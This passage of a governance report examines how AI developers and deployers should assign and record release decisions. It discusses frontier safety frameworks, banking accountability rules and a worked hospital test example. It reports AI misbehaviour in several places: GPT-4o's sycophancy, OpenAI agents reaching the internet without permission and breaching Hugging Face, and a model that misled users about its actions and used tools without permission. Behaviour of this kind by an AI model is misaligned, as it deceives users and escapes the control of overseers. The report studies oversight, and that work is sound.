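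A committee may know more than any single executive and be harder to pressure. It can act as the decider if its rules set the membership, the quorum and what happens in a tie, and if it records how each member voted. Bovens's objection to holding any member of a group to account is weakest for small committees with such rules. A large committee without them is better suited to advising a single decider.

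### Why the evaluator should not report to the product head

A product head is supposed to want the launch. If the evaluators report to the product head, that person controls their budget, schedule and promotions. This can distort the evidence even if nobody falsifies a result. The product head might allow four days for tests that need three weeks, or ask only whether the new model is worse than the old one. The person deciding on the release would then receive a reassuring report that doesn't mention what the evaluators left out.

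Evaluators should report to a head of safety or risk who can go directly to the person who decides on the release. The product team can correct factual errors and add comments, but it cannot change the findings. The drawback is that evaluators outside the product team may hear about a new feature late or misunderstand it. They can still work with the product team every day, as long as someone outside that team sets their pay and decides when testing is complete.

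In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and divided the work among senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, notes that nobody disputes that the work went to senior staff in existing teams, and argues that no single team now has the full picture.

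These research leaders report to the head of safety, which is the right arrangement in principle. An auditor would still want to know whether they also help build the capabilities they assess, and who combines their separate findings before a release.

### What six developers have written down

The table compares the safety frameworks of six developers. The Anthropic entries describe version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), and the OpenAI entries describe the April 2025 version of the *Preparedness Framework*. The other rows describe 2025 versions, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares with the frameworks of eight other companies.

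| Developer | Who evaluates and challenges | Who decides | Who else can stop or reverse it | Who is told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | In-house experts; internal reviewers and usually outside ones | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and trust, whose approval is needed in one type of case | Board, trust and staff; the public, with redactions |
| OpenAI | Evaluation staff; Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a person the chief executive designates | Board | Board's safety committee; staff on request; the public for major releases |
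| Google DeepMind | No executive risk officer | A governance body; no person named | Veto unstated | Governments, in serious cases, as an aim |
| Meta | Reviewers from several disciplines; no executive risk officer | A leadership team; members unnamed | Veto unstated | The public, through model documentation |
| Microsoft | No executive risk officer; some role for internal audit | Designated senior executives | Veto unstated | The public, about capabilities and limits |
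| xAI | No executive risk officer | Unstated | Veto unstated | The public, through evaluation results |

Proposing a release is the role the companies describe least. Neither Anthropic's approval procedure nor OpenAI's list of decision roles identifies who does it.

#### Anthropic

Anthropic's experts assess the risks of its models and draft a Risk Report, and colleagues then look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, jointly decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether any resulting plans for development or release can go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with powers over the company's governance. The board and the trust must also approve the report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models already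 pose.

The Officer's duties can conflict because the same person approves relevant releases, interprets the policy, oversees compliance with it and receives reports of possible breaches. Anthropic reduces the conflict by letting staff report to at least one executive who does not answer to the Officer. If the complaint concerns the Officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The company also shares the unredacted report with at least 200 employees, who can compare it with what they know.

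The policy's approval procedure does not cover a disagreement between the chief executive and the Officer. The Officer has a veto if both must agree, but is an adviser if the chief executive's view prevails. The duty to approve releases suggests a veto, but the governance section doesn't specify who can dismiss the Officer, and the veto would be worth little if the chief executive could dismiss the Officer for using it.

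#### OpenAI

OpenAI's framework is clearer about who decides. The Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and recommends what to do. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and accepts any residual risk. The board can reverse that decision. Because the chief executive can delegate, an outsider needs the record of each release to know who made the decision.

The group's power to challenge is weaker than its name suggests. OpenAI's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who settles any decision the group needs to make. Leadership can also decide without the group taking part, since, as OpenAI puts it, the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". A company has good reason to stop an advisory body from delaying indefinitely, since that body would in effect become the decider, but it can do so by setting a deadline for the group's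 advice rather than allowing a release without any.

The company that answers to regulators may not be the one that made the release decision. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for California's SB 53 and the EU code, makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for complying with SB 53. It names OpenAI Ireland Limited as the provider in the EU, where that company's board oversees systemic risk. For details of release decisions, it refers readers to the separate Preparedness Framework, which gives the final decision to the chief executive or a designee. The Irish company could therefore have to explain to the European Commission a decision made in California. The *Frontier Governance Framework* does not explicitly give the Irish board power to keep a model off the European market.

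### The study of twelve frameworks

Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of the twelve companies that had published one after promising to do so at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. They used 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance.

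Each criterion received one of seven scores. A company scored 0 per cent if its framework didn't mention the practice, 50 per cent for a moderately detailed account with important gaps, and 100 per cent for an exemplary one. A promise that the company "will" do something scored higher than a statement that it "may consider" it. Two researchers divided the initial scoring between them, and two others reviewed all the scores for consistency.

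The median overall score was 18 per cent. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, just ahead of OpenAI with 33, and Cohere scored lowest with 8. The researchers also calculated that a company copying the best provision found for each criterion would score 51 per cent overall and 75 per cent for governance, where the median was only 20. Most companies could therefore improve their governance a good deal by adopting roles that a competitor has already described.

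| What the researchers looked for | Highest score | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| Named risk owners | Microsoft, 75% | NVIDIA and Anthropic 50%; six companies at 10% or below |
| An executive risk officer | Anthropic, 75% | G42 and Cohere 25%; nine companies at 0% |
| A management risk committee | G42, 90% | Meta 25%; ten companies at 0% |
| Rules for deciding whether to go ahead | Six companies, 75% | xAI and Cohere 10% |
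| An advisory committee | OpenAI, 90% | Meta and Naver 25%; Anthropic 10% |
| People who can challenge management | OpenAI and G42, 50% | Seven companies at 10% or below |
| Internal audit of AI risk | Microsoft, 50% | G42 and Anthropic 25%; seven companies at 0% |

G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, was the only one in SaferAI's study with a full management risk committee. Its four members are the chief responsible AI officer, the head of responsible AI, the head of technology risk and the general counsel, none of whom runs a product. G42's score may deserve some caution because SaferAI helped the company write its framework, as the researchers disclose.

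The table makes decision rights look clearer than they are. Nine of the twelve companies scored at least 50 per cent for their rules on going ahead, but Stelling and colleagues also found that it was often unclear who had the final decision or a veto. A framework can set detailed conditions for a release and still leave an unnamed leadership team to judge whether the model meets them.

#### What the scores cannot show

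The researchers scored documents, so a company with good unpublished practices could score badly. A company could also score well and then ignore its promises. The researchers cite xAI, which had committed to share evaluation results but released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the usual summary of a model's tests and limits.

The researchers also scored whether a process existed, without judging whether it was a good one. OpenAI earned 75 per cent for its clear decision rules, although those rules let its leadership bypass the advisory group. A company could do well on that criterion even if it gave one reckless executive sole power over releases. The percentages record the researchers' judgement of how fully a text covers a list of topics, so Anthropic's score of 34 per cent does not mean that it is a third of the way to safety. Other assessors have ranked some of the companies differently.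 AI Lab Watch, for instance, put Google DeepMind far ahead of Meta, while this study put Meta one point ahead.

The scores are most useful to a company's auditor as a source of questions. If the company scores zero for having an executive risk officer, the auditor has good reason to ask who does that work in practice.

#### Changes since the study

The scores for Anthropic apply to version 2.2 of its policy, which the company rewrote in February 2026 and has revised four times since. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, recounts that the first version committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In the current version, Anthropic separates its own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. Much more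 now depends on the judgement of the chief executive and the Officer, so it matters more who they are and who can overrule them. In April, the trust gained the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports, according to Anthropic's version history (2026).

A recent pause at Anthropic shows how much discretion company leaders still have over releases. On 30 November, chief executive Dario Amodei announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Two days later, Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as its current policy. That version lets the company pause whenever it chooses, but a chief executive who can start a pause at his own discretion may also be able to end it.

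OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because the framework no longer suited the models the company was building. In April 2025, it had written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the "Critical" level of capability. OpenAI was still applying the existing framework on 1 September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached that level for cybersecurity.

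### Personal accountability in British banking

British banks have had to name responsible individuals since March 2016, when the Senior Managers Regime took effect for them. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded in *Changing Banking for Good* (2013) that senior bankers had avoided responsibility by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. Parliament responded by creating the regime, which now covers most of the financial industry.

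A bank needs a regulator's approval before it appoints someone to a senior post such as chief executive, chief risk officer or head of internal audit. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities, and the bank keeps a map showing how the statements fit together. If the bank breaks a rule, regulators can look up which manager was responsible for that area. They can penalise that manager if they prove that he or she did not take the steps a person in that position could reasonably have taken to prevent the breach. Parliament first intended to make managers prove their own innocence but dropped that provision before it took effect.

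A failed computer migration at the bank TSB closely resembles a bad AI release. In April 2018 TSB moved its customers to a new platform, which a company in its parent group had built and would run. The platform failed, and many customers lost access to their accounts or had trouble making payments. Regulators fined TSB £48.65 million in 2022. The following year the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks' soundness, fined the former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to ensure that TSB supervised the supplier properly and checked whether it was ready. A hospital director who accepts a developer's assurance that a triage model works could fail in the same way.

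The evidence that the regime changes behaviour is encouraging but fairly weak. In the Prudential Regulation Authority's 2020 evaluation, the great majority of firms said the regime had improved conduct, but they were answering their own regulator and had an obvious reason to answer favourably. The regime also began for all banks at the same time, alongside other reforms, so there is no good comparison group. Regulators have fined few senior managers under it. This could mean that managers are behaving better, or that managers can easily document reasonable steps and regulators find it hard to disprove them.

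The regime also costs money and slows appointments. In July 2025 the Treasury and the regulators proposed simplifying it while keeping the principle of individual responsibility.

An AI developer could adopt the statements and the map now, without any new law. It could also require an outgoing manager to write a handover note, so that a successor could not claim to be unaware of known problems. It could not copy the regulators' power to reject an appointment or ban someone from the industry, which gives a bank's manager a personal reason to resist a chief executive who wants to cut corners. The audits that Illinois will require from 2028 partly address this gap by examining whether senior staff have enough authority.

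### Does naming one person create a scapegoat?

One objection to naming a decision-maker is that a company will appoint someone to take the blame. It might make a middle manager its AI accountability officer, keep the real decisions with the chief executive, and dismiss the officer after an accident. The public would see someone punished, and the company could carry on as before. This would repeat Elish's moral crumple zone further up the organisation.

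The TSB case partly supports this worry. Abarca was the only individual the regulators fined over the failed move, although a project of that size involved the chief executive and the whole board. Naming people can also make them defensive. A manager who fears a personal fine may collect signatures and reassuring letters instead of looking for faults, or may reject a system that would have helped patients, because nobody is fined for rejecting one.

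But organisations without named deciders produce scapegoats too, as Elish's cases show. When nobody has recorded who approved a system, suspicion easily falls on whoever was closest to the accident, who usually has the least power to defend themselves. A record that the medical director approved the triage model against the safety office's advice would protect the nurse.

The objection is therefore strongest against naming someone who lacks real authority. The named decider should be the chief executive or someone senior enough to refuse a launch that the chief executive wants. The decider needs direct access to the evaluators' findings, and enough money and time to order more tests. Dismissing a risk officer should require the board's agreement. After an accident, the decider should be judged on whether he or she took reasonable steps given what was known, since penalizing every bad outcome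 would punish bad luck.

The organisation should remain liable alongside the individual, so that it gains little by blaming one person. TSB, for example, was fined almost 600 times as much as Abarca. An auditor can look for the same problem before anything goes wrong by asking for cases in which the named person refused or delayed a release and checking what happened next. If there are none after several years, either every proposal was sound or the person has no real power to refuse.

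## Making and recording the release decision

A decider with real authority can still make a bad decision if the evidence arrives late, describes an older version of the model or leaves out the objections. An organisation can guard against this by doing the work in a fixed order:

1. Write down the criteria before testing starts.
2. Freeze the version of the system.
3. Assemble the evidence.
4. Collect dissent in writing.
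5. Judge the residual risk.
6. Set conditions.
7. Sign.
8. State what would reopen the decision.

Setting limits before managers see the evaluation results makes it harder to fit the release decision to a launch date. Managers who have already seen the results can pick a limit that the model happens to meet.

### Criteria before tests

A useful criterion names a measure, a limit, a test method and a consequence. "Safe for patients with heart attacks" has none of these. Suppose the hospital adds an alarm to its triage model. The alarm sends patients straight to a doctor if their symptoms suggest a heart attack, whatever score the model gives them. The medical director could write that the alarm may miss no more than 1 per cent of heart attacks, that analysts will test it on a random sample of 400 past cases, and that the hospital won't use the model if the alarm fails.

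#### Two failures in 400 tests

The analysts run the test, and the alarm misses 2 of the 400 heart attacks. The observed failure rate is 0.5 per cent, half the limit. But 400 patients are only a sample, and the alarm may do worse on future patients. Statisticians express this doubt with an upper bound. The one-sided 95 per cent upper bound is the failure rate *p* at which a sample of 400 would contain two or fewer failures only 5 per cent of the time:

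(1 − p)⁴⁰⁰ + 400p(1 − p)³⁹⁹ + 79,800p²(1 − p)³⁹⁸ = 0.05

The three terms are the chances of no failures, one failure and two failures. The last coefficient is 79,800, the number of ways to pick two patients from 400. The solution is about 0.0157, so the upper bound is roughly 1.6 per cent.

The alarm therefore passes if the 1 per cent limit applies to the observed rate, and fails if the limit applies to the upper bound. The director's rule didn't specify which. In a hospital that sees 500 heart attacks a year, the alarm would miss two or three patients at the observed rate of 0.5 per cent, and about eight at the upper bound.

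The two readings protect against different mistakes:

| Reading of the 1% limit | Failures allowed in 400 cases | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.5% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed rate must not exceed it | 4 | 95% | 28% |
| Upper bound must not exceed it | 0 | 13% | 0.2% |

The hospital would accept an unacceptable alarm more than a quarter of the time under the first reading, and would reject most good ones under the second. The second reading suits a safeguard against death, but it requires more test cases. With 2,000 cases, the hospital could allow 12 misses, and an alarm with a true miss rate of 0.5 per cent would pass about 79 per cent of the time.

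The hospital must also choose the number of cases in advance. If it sees two misses in 400 and keeps adding cases until the upper bound drops below 1 per cent, it gives a bad alarm repeated chances to pass. Statisticians have methods for checking results along the way, but these require stricter limits at each check, and analysts must plan for them before starting.

The calculation assumes that the test cases are independent and resemble those the safeguard will handle. That is reasonable for a random sample of recent patients, but not for a developer testing whether a chatbot refuses to help make weapons. The developer's 400 prompts may be variations on 20 ideas, and a determined attacker will keep looking for wording that works, so the real failure rate could be well above 1.6 per cent. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI similarly treats the result of a single attempt to draw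 out a model's dangerous abilities as a minimum, since users may later find better methods.

### A frozen version and all the evidence

The evidence applies to one version of a system. That version includes the model, its standing instructions, its filters and score thresholds, and the tools and data it can reach. If the supplier updates the triage model on Tuesday, the tests that the analysts finished on Monday may no longer apply. The same is true when a developer fixes a fault found in testing, because the fix can cause another problem. The evaluators should rerun at least the tests that the change could affect, and the decider should approve only the version they tested.

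The evaluators then put together a file for the decider. It should cover every test they ran, including those they abandoned or repeated. Otherwise a product team can run a test five times and submit the best result without the decider knowing. The file should also list what the evaluators did not test and why, and state how much time they asked for and how much they got.

A release file can be honest but incomplete. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic. It flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company reported that its standard evaluations had looked good and that the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour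 felt slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy, but OpenAI had no release test for it. The company released the update because of the users' reaction and later called this the wrong decision.

The first failure was that the release criteria included no measure of sycophancy. The only warning was therefore the testers' unease, and OpenAI had not decided in advance how much weight to give it against good test results. People tend to like being flattered, so high user ratings are poor evidence that a model is not flattering them. OpenAI has since promised to block launches over behavioural problems even when the evidence is only qualitative and user tests look good.

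### Dissent in writing

The GPT-4o testers' doubts at least reached the people who decided, which doesn't always happen. On the evening before the space shuttle Challenger's fatal flight in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made its booster rockets, advised against launching in the cold, but their managers overruled them. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that the officials who made the final decision did not know the engineers still objected.

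Written dissent makes this less likely. Before the decision meeting, each evaluator and reviewer answers the same three questions: would you release this version, what is the best reason not to, and what evidence would change your mind? Anyone with no objection signs a statement to that effect, so that silence isn't mistaken for agreement. The decider receives the answers unedited and replies to each objection in the record. The decider may reject an objection but must give a relevant reason.

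Months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, two employees emailed top executives to warn that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, describes messages that the Times had seen. The executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. According to the employees, the company added no security measures.

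The executives' answer explained why OpenAI was in a hurry, but gave no reason to think the monitoring was good enough. The reports don't establish who wrote the answer. Employees told the Times that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made most day-to-day security decisions, and that chief executive Sam Altman was not deeply involved. *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary, includes both that account and OpenAI's reply. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company takes every safety report and concern seriously and has internal channels for raising them, and acknowledged it needs to improve its safety work faster.

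People will not put objections in writing if they expect to lose their jobs for it. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety team, two of whom, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on its investigation of the Hugging Face incident. The three then published a letter saying the dismissals had made colleagues afraid to speak (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information. It denies punishing them for being outspoken or for working with outside researchers, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

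OpenAI has not disclosed the specific violations, so outsiders can't judge who is right. Even a justified dismissal can frighten other staff if nobody they trust has checked it. A company could require a board member to review the dismissal of anyone who has recently objected to a release. The reviewer could then tell staff whether the objection contributed to the dismissal, without revealing confidential details.

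### Fixed thresholds or overall judgement

The decider uses the evidence and objections to judge the residual risk, and can either compare the results with fixed thresholds or weigh everything together. Anthropic moved partly from the first approach to the second when it rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026.

The thresholds in the original policy were levels of capability, such as being able to help make biological weapons, and each one required stricter safeguards. In its explanation of the change, Anthropic credits these requirements with leading it to develop increasingly accurate filters that block dangerous content about chemical and biological weapons. The company put the full set of safeguards into effect in May 2025.

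#### Why Anthropic changed its approach

Anthropic found it much harder than expected to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, a problem it calls the "zone of ambiguity". By early 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But passing those tests did not show that the risk was high, since knowing biology is different from making a weapon in a laboratory. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out. The results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

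Another difficulty was that the policy might eventually require the impossible. For example, the research organisation RAND believes it is not currently possible to protect a model from theft by the most capable state hackers. Anthropic had left its highest safeguard levels largely undefined. It could have defined them to be easy to meet, but decided that this would defeat the policy's purpose.

Thresholds can also distort the evidence. GovAI reports Anthropic's concern that its old policy gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, because doing so could trigger enormous costs or a pause.

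Under the new policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report explains how its models' capabilities, the possible threats and the safeguards relate to each other, and it estimates the overall risk. Anthropic keeps some fixed commitments, including its existing protections against models helping with chemical and biological weapons. It also publishes a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals and grades its own progress toward them.

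#### The case against the change

GovAI's reviewers at first viewed the new policy rather negatively. They were most concerned that Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause, which made it more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They doubt that a report that admits to high risk and then justifies going ahead would provoke the same outcry as breaking a public promise to pause. Other companies might also use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Anthropic still sets its own goals and decides what to remove from the public reports.

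The reviewers became more positive after studying the policy closely. The old commitment had always been weaker than it looked, because a clause allowed Anthropic to relax its safeguards if competitors did not have similar ones. They thought it better for Anthropic to admit this than to leave a promise in place that it would not follow. They also valued the Risk Reports, since no other frontier developer explained its decisions to go ahead in such a structured way.

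A threshold can still work when the evidence is unclear, as long as the rule states what to do in case of doubt, so Anthropic's argument from ambiguity is less decisive than it first appears. Anthropic's own practice was to apply the stricter safeguards when it could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, and OpenAI's framework describes the same precaution. The hospital does much the same when it applies its limit to the upper bound. Some harmless models may get stricter safeguards than they need, but the companies don't have to wait for proof of danger.

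This precaution can't remove the burden of the response. One company could manage filters on its own, but not years of delay while competitors carried on. The best argument for Anthropic's change is therefore that its higher thresholds were attached to actions it was unlikely to take, while the best argument against it is that a company under commercial pressure shouldn't be the one to decide when a promise has become too hard to keep.

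#### Combining the two

Most organisations need both fixed limits and judgement. A fixed limit works well where people can measure the risk reliably and know what they will do if a system exceeds it, as with missed heart attacks. Judgement has to cover the rest, including risks that nobody thought of when writing the criteria. Failing to meet a limit should block the release, but meeting it shouldn't oblige anyone to go ahead. Under that rule, OpenAI could have stopped the GPT-4o update because of its testers' unease.

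OpenAI's governance framework sets in advance the performance levels that suggest a model may have reached a higher tier of risk. The company then makes a "holistic judgment" based on all the evidence, including how reliable the tests were. This lets experts discount a badly designed test, but it also lets them explain away an unwelcome result. An organisation can limit this risk by requiring board approval to override a threshold, and by keeping the original threshold on record next to the reason for departing from it.

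Auditing a judgement also takes a much fuller record than auditing a threshold. An auditor checks a threshold by comparing a number with a limit, but for a judgement has to examine whether the decision-maker considered the main evidence, answered the objections and treated similar cases alike.

### Conditions and a signature

The decider can usually approve a limited release. The medical director might approve the triage model for adults only, on day shifts for the first month, with a nurse checking every patient with chest pain whom the model ranks as low priority. Each condition needs an owner and a way to check that staff are meeting it. "Monitor performance closely" provides neither, so the medical director could instead write "The head of the emergency department reports missed heart attacks to the safety office every Monday," which names an owner and can be checked from the reports.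 The approval should also have an expiry date, so that use of the model ends unless the hospital renews it.

The text above the signature should state the risk that the signer accepts. A medical director who signs off a heart attack alarm under the word "Approved" commits to very little. A better statement would be "I accept that the alarm may miss up to about 1.6 per cent of heart attacks, because nurses working without it miss more." Having to sign that statement gives the director a reason to find out how many heart attacks the nurses miss.

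The signature has to come before anyone outside the test team uses the system. In 2022, Microsoft ran small tests in India that mixed results from an early version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released, into its Bing search engine. The two companies had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review such uses, but the tests began before the board had reviewed them. When the New York Times reported this in June 2024, Microsoft first denied that the tests had used GPT-4, then confirmed that they had and that the board had approved them only later. According to Keach Hagey's *The Optimist* (2025), a book about Sam Altman and OpenAI, OpenAI's independent directors learned of the missing approval when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway, just after a six-hour OpenAI board meeting at which nobody had mentioned it.

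This can happen without anyone deciding to break a rule. Engineers at large internet companies constantly try out changes on a small share of users and may not think of this as a release. But the people in India who used Bing still received the model's answers, and a later approval could not protect them. A release procedure should therefore count any use by outsiders as a release, however small the trial. The company can enforce this by building its publishing system to reject any model without an approval number. If a partner holds a copy of the model, the contract should require the partner to do the same.

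### What would reopen the decision

Some of the assumptions behind an approval will stop being true, so the decider should list in advance the events that would suspend the approval or require a new one. At the hospital, these might include an update from the supplier, a plan to use the model for children, two missed heart attacks in one month, or a new study showing that the model is unreliable for some group of patients.

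Under its governance framework, OpenAI documents its reasons for accepting a model's risks and the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons may no longer hold. For models covered by the EU's rules, it updates its report to the regulator if something has materially undermined the case for accepting the risk, such as further training, a new connection to other systems or a serious incident. Every six months, it also considers whether its most capable models need an updated report.

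OpenAI won't consider an update necessary if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. This exception avoids paperwork about a model that is about to be replaced, but it looks too generous because planned releases are sometimes delayed and customers may keep using the older model after the new one comes out.

The Hugging Face incident shows what can happen without a clear trigger. In late May 2026, a team at OpenAI saw agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) reaching the internet without permission. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the evaluation continued. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and the staff on call decided they did not need to stop the evaluation. The breach followed in July. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*,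 quotes OpenAI's technical report, in which the company concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

OpenAI added that it was writing with the benefit of hindsight, and it deserves some allowance for that, because security staff see many alerts and learn only later which ones mattered. But a decider could have anticipated unauthorised internet access before the evaluation began, and stated in the approval that any such access would suspend the run until the decider agreed to restart it. The staff on call in June would then have had an instruction to follow, instead of weighing a vague suspicion against a busy test schedule.

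### Decisions on internal use

The incident involved two models, and OpenAI attributed most of the intrusion to one that it used only for internal research. A procedure that starts when a company prepares to sell a model would not have applied to that one.

Internal use involves fewer people than public release, and the company knows who they are. But the company may give an internal model access to company code, passwords and computing systems, often before the safety tests are complete and with fewer filters. A developer therefore needs a new decision at each of at least four stages: the first tests in which the model can use tools or a network, everyday use by employees, a limited trial with outsiders, and general release.

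Published policies only partly cover the early stages. OpenAI's governance framework applies to models it has deployed externally and "in some cases internally", where the risk is that a model gets around its overseers. Anthropic's Risk Reports include internal models if the company determines they could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. Each company decides which of its internal models qualify. Constantin notes that European rules may not cover the model that OpenAI blamed for the breach.

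A developer produces too many versions of a model to hold a meeting about each, so it can approve a class of models in advance. Researchers might have standing permission to test any version that scores below a certain level, in an environment with no outside connection. They would need a new decision to test a version that reached that level or to give any version more access.

The first tests have to take place before anyone knows what the model can do, so the first approval has to be based on the strength of the containment and on what the previous model could do, rather than on test results. Whoever gives this approval should assume that the new model is more capable. They are approving the test environment as much as the model, and should ask for evidence that somebody has tried to break out of it.

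### Release pressure

Every step in this procedure takes time, and managers can see the drawbacks of delay at once. The harm from a bad release is uncertain, may come much later and may fall on somebody else. David Robinson, who led the work on the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned and criticised the company's pace in an essay for The Atlantic in October 2026. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), Robinson thinks the sprint from launch to launch leaves too little room for care. OpenAI says that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

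Robinson also criticizes iterative deployment, OpenAI's practice of releasing models, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards. In a passage quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), Robinson argues that this "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures are growing as the systems become more capable. The method can reveal faults that appear only when millions of people use a model. It worked tolerably well for GPT-4o, which OpenAI could withdraw within days. It is much less suitable for a model that can break into other companies' computers, because withdrawing the model does not undo the damage.

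An organisation can reduce the pressure to launch on schedule with some simple rules. Evaluators can estimate how long their tests will take before anyone sets a launch date. The marketing department can wait for the signature before announcing the date. Managers' bonuses can depend on something other than launching on time. If the decider shortens the tests, the record can include who asked for this and which tests the evaluators dropped.

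#### A release that OpenAI cancelled

OpenAI resisted the pressure in September 2026, when it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reports for the Wall Street Journal that the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it was more deceptive and sometimes misled users about what it had done. She said it was also more likely to go ahead with a task without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

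Several parts of the release process worked in this case. OpenAI had tests for deception and for exceeding permission, whereas a year earlier it had lacked tests for sycophancy. It compared the new model with the old one, which made the decline visible. The researchers' concerns changed the outcome even though the new model was more capable and nearly ready for launch.

The case is weaker evidence that the procedure would work in ordinary times. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, notes that OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models a week earlier, after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions. The announcement also came the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. OpenAI had strong outside reasons for caution as well as bad test results. Jain said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", but this leaves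 unclear whether OpenAI had set a limit before testing or made a judgement afterwards, which an auditor with access to the record could find out.

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives OpenAI credit but argues that a private company should not be responsible for deciding whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. No internal procedure can fully answer this objection, because the organisation that would profit from a release still decides. A public authority would have less to gain from a launch, but it would need much the same evidence and would depend on the developer's tests unless it could run its own.

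### What the record must contain

A good record lets someone who was not there work out what the decider knew, what they chose and why. Without one, people can be wrong about whether an approval exists. Hagey describes a board meeting at which Altman told directors that the joint safety board had approved three somewhat controversial additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for proof and found that the safety board had approved only one.

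| Part of the record | What it should contain | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Version | An exact identifier for the model, plus its instructions, filters, settings and access | Whether the organisation released what it had tested |
| Criteria | Measures, limits and test methods, with the date of each change | Whether anyone moved a limit after seeing the results |
| Evidence | Every test, with raw results, known gaps, and the time requested and given | Whether the summary left out bad results |
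| Dissent | Each reviewer's answers and the decider's replies | Whether the replies dealt with the objections |
| Residual risk | The remaining risk, the expected benefit, the alternatives and the reason for accepting | Whether the reasoning fits the evidence and earlier decisions |
| Conditions | Each condition with its owner, deadline and measure | Whether staff met the conditions |
| Signature | Name, role, date and time, and the source of any delegated authority | Whether the right person signed before the first use |
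| Reopening | The events that suspend the approval, and its expiry date | Whether such an event occurred and what people did |

The record must also be hard to rewrite. Staff should be able to add corrections but not delete earlier entries, and the system should timestamp each entry. The developer should keep a copy of the approved version of the model for as long as anyone might question the decision, so that an auditor can repeat the tests. A deployer such as the hospital often can't copy the supplier's model, but it can keep the inputs and outputs from its own tests and require the supplier, by contract, to preserve the version.

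Company lawyers may advise against writing all this down, because a written objection could help someone who later sues. That risk is real, but employees can still testify about objections left out of the record, and as the OpenAI emails show, warnings tend to exist somewhere in writing anyway. The record also protects a decider who took reasonable care and was unlucky. A medical director who can produce the test results, the safety office's objection and a sensible reply to it is in a much better position than one who only remembers a discussion.

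The more serious danger is that people fill in the forms without thinking. Long forms for trivial changes encourage this, so the effort should match the risk. A spelling correction in the triage model's display needs one line. A change to how the model behaves needs at least a page covering what changed, what the evaluators tested, who objected and who approved it, even if the engineers consider it minor. Developers can misjudge how much an update will change a model's behavior, as OpenAI did when it expected the GPT-4o update to be fairly subtle.

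The organisation can test a record before an audit by giving it to a colleague from another department and asking them why the system was approved. If the colleague can't tell whether the 1 per cent limit applied to the observed failure rate or to the upper bound, the medical director should settle the question before signing.

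## Internal audit and oversight by the board

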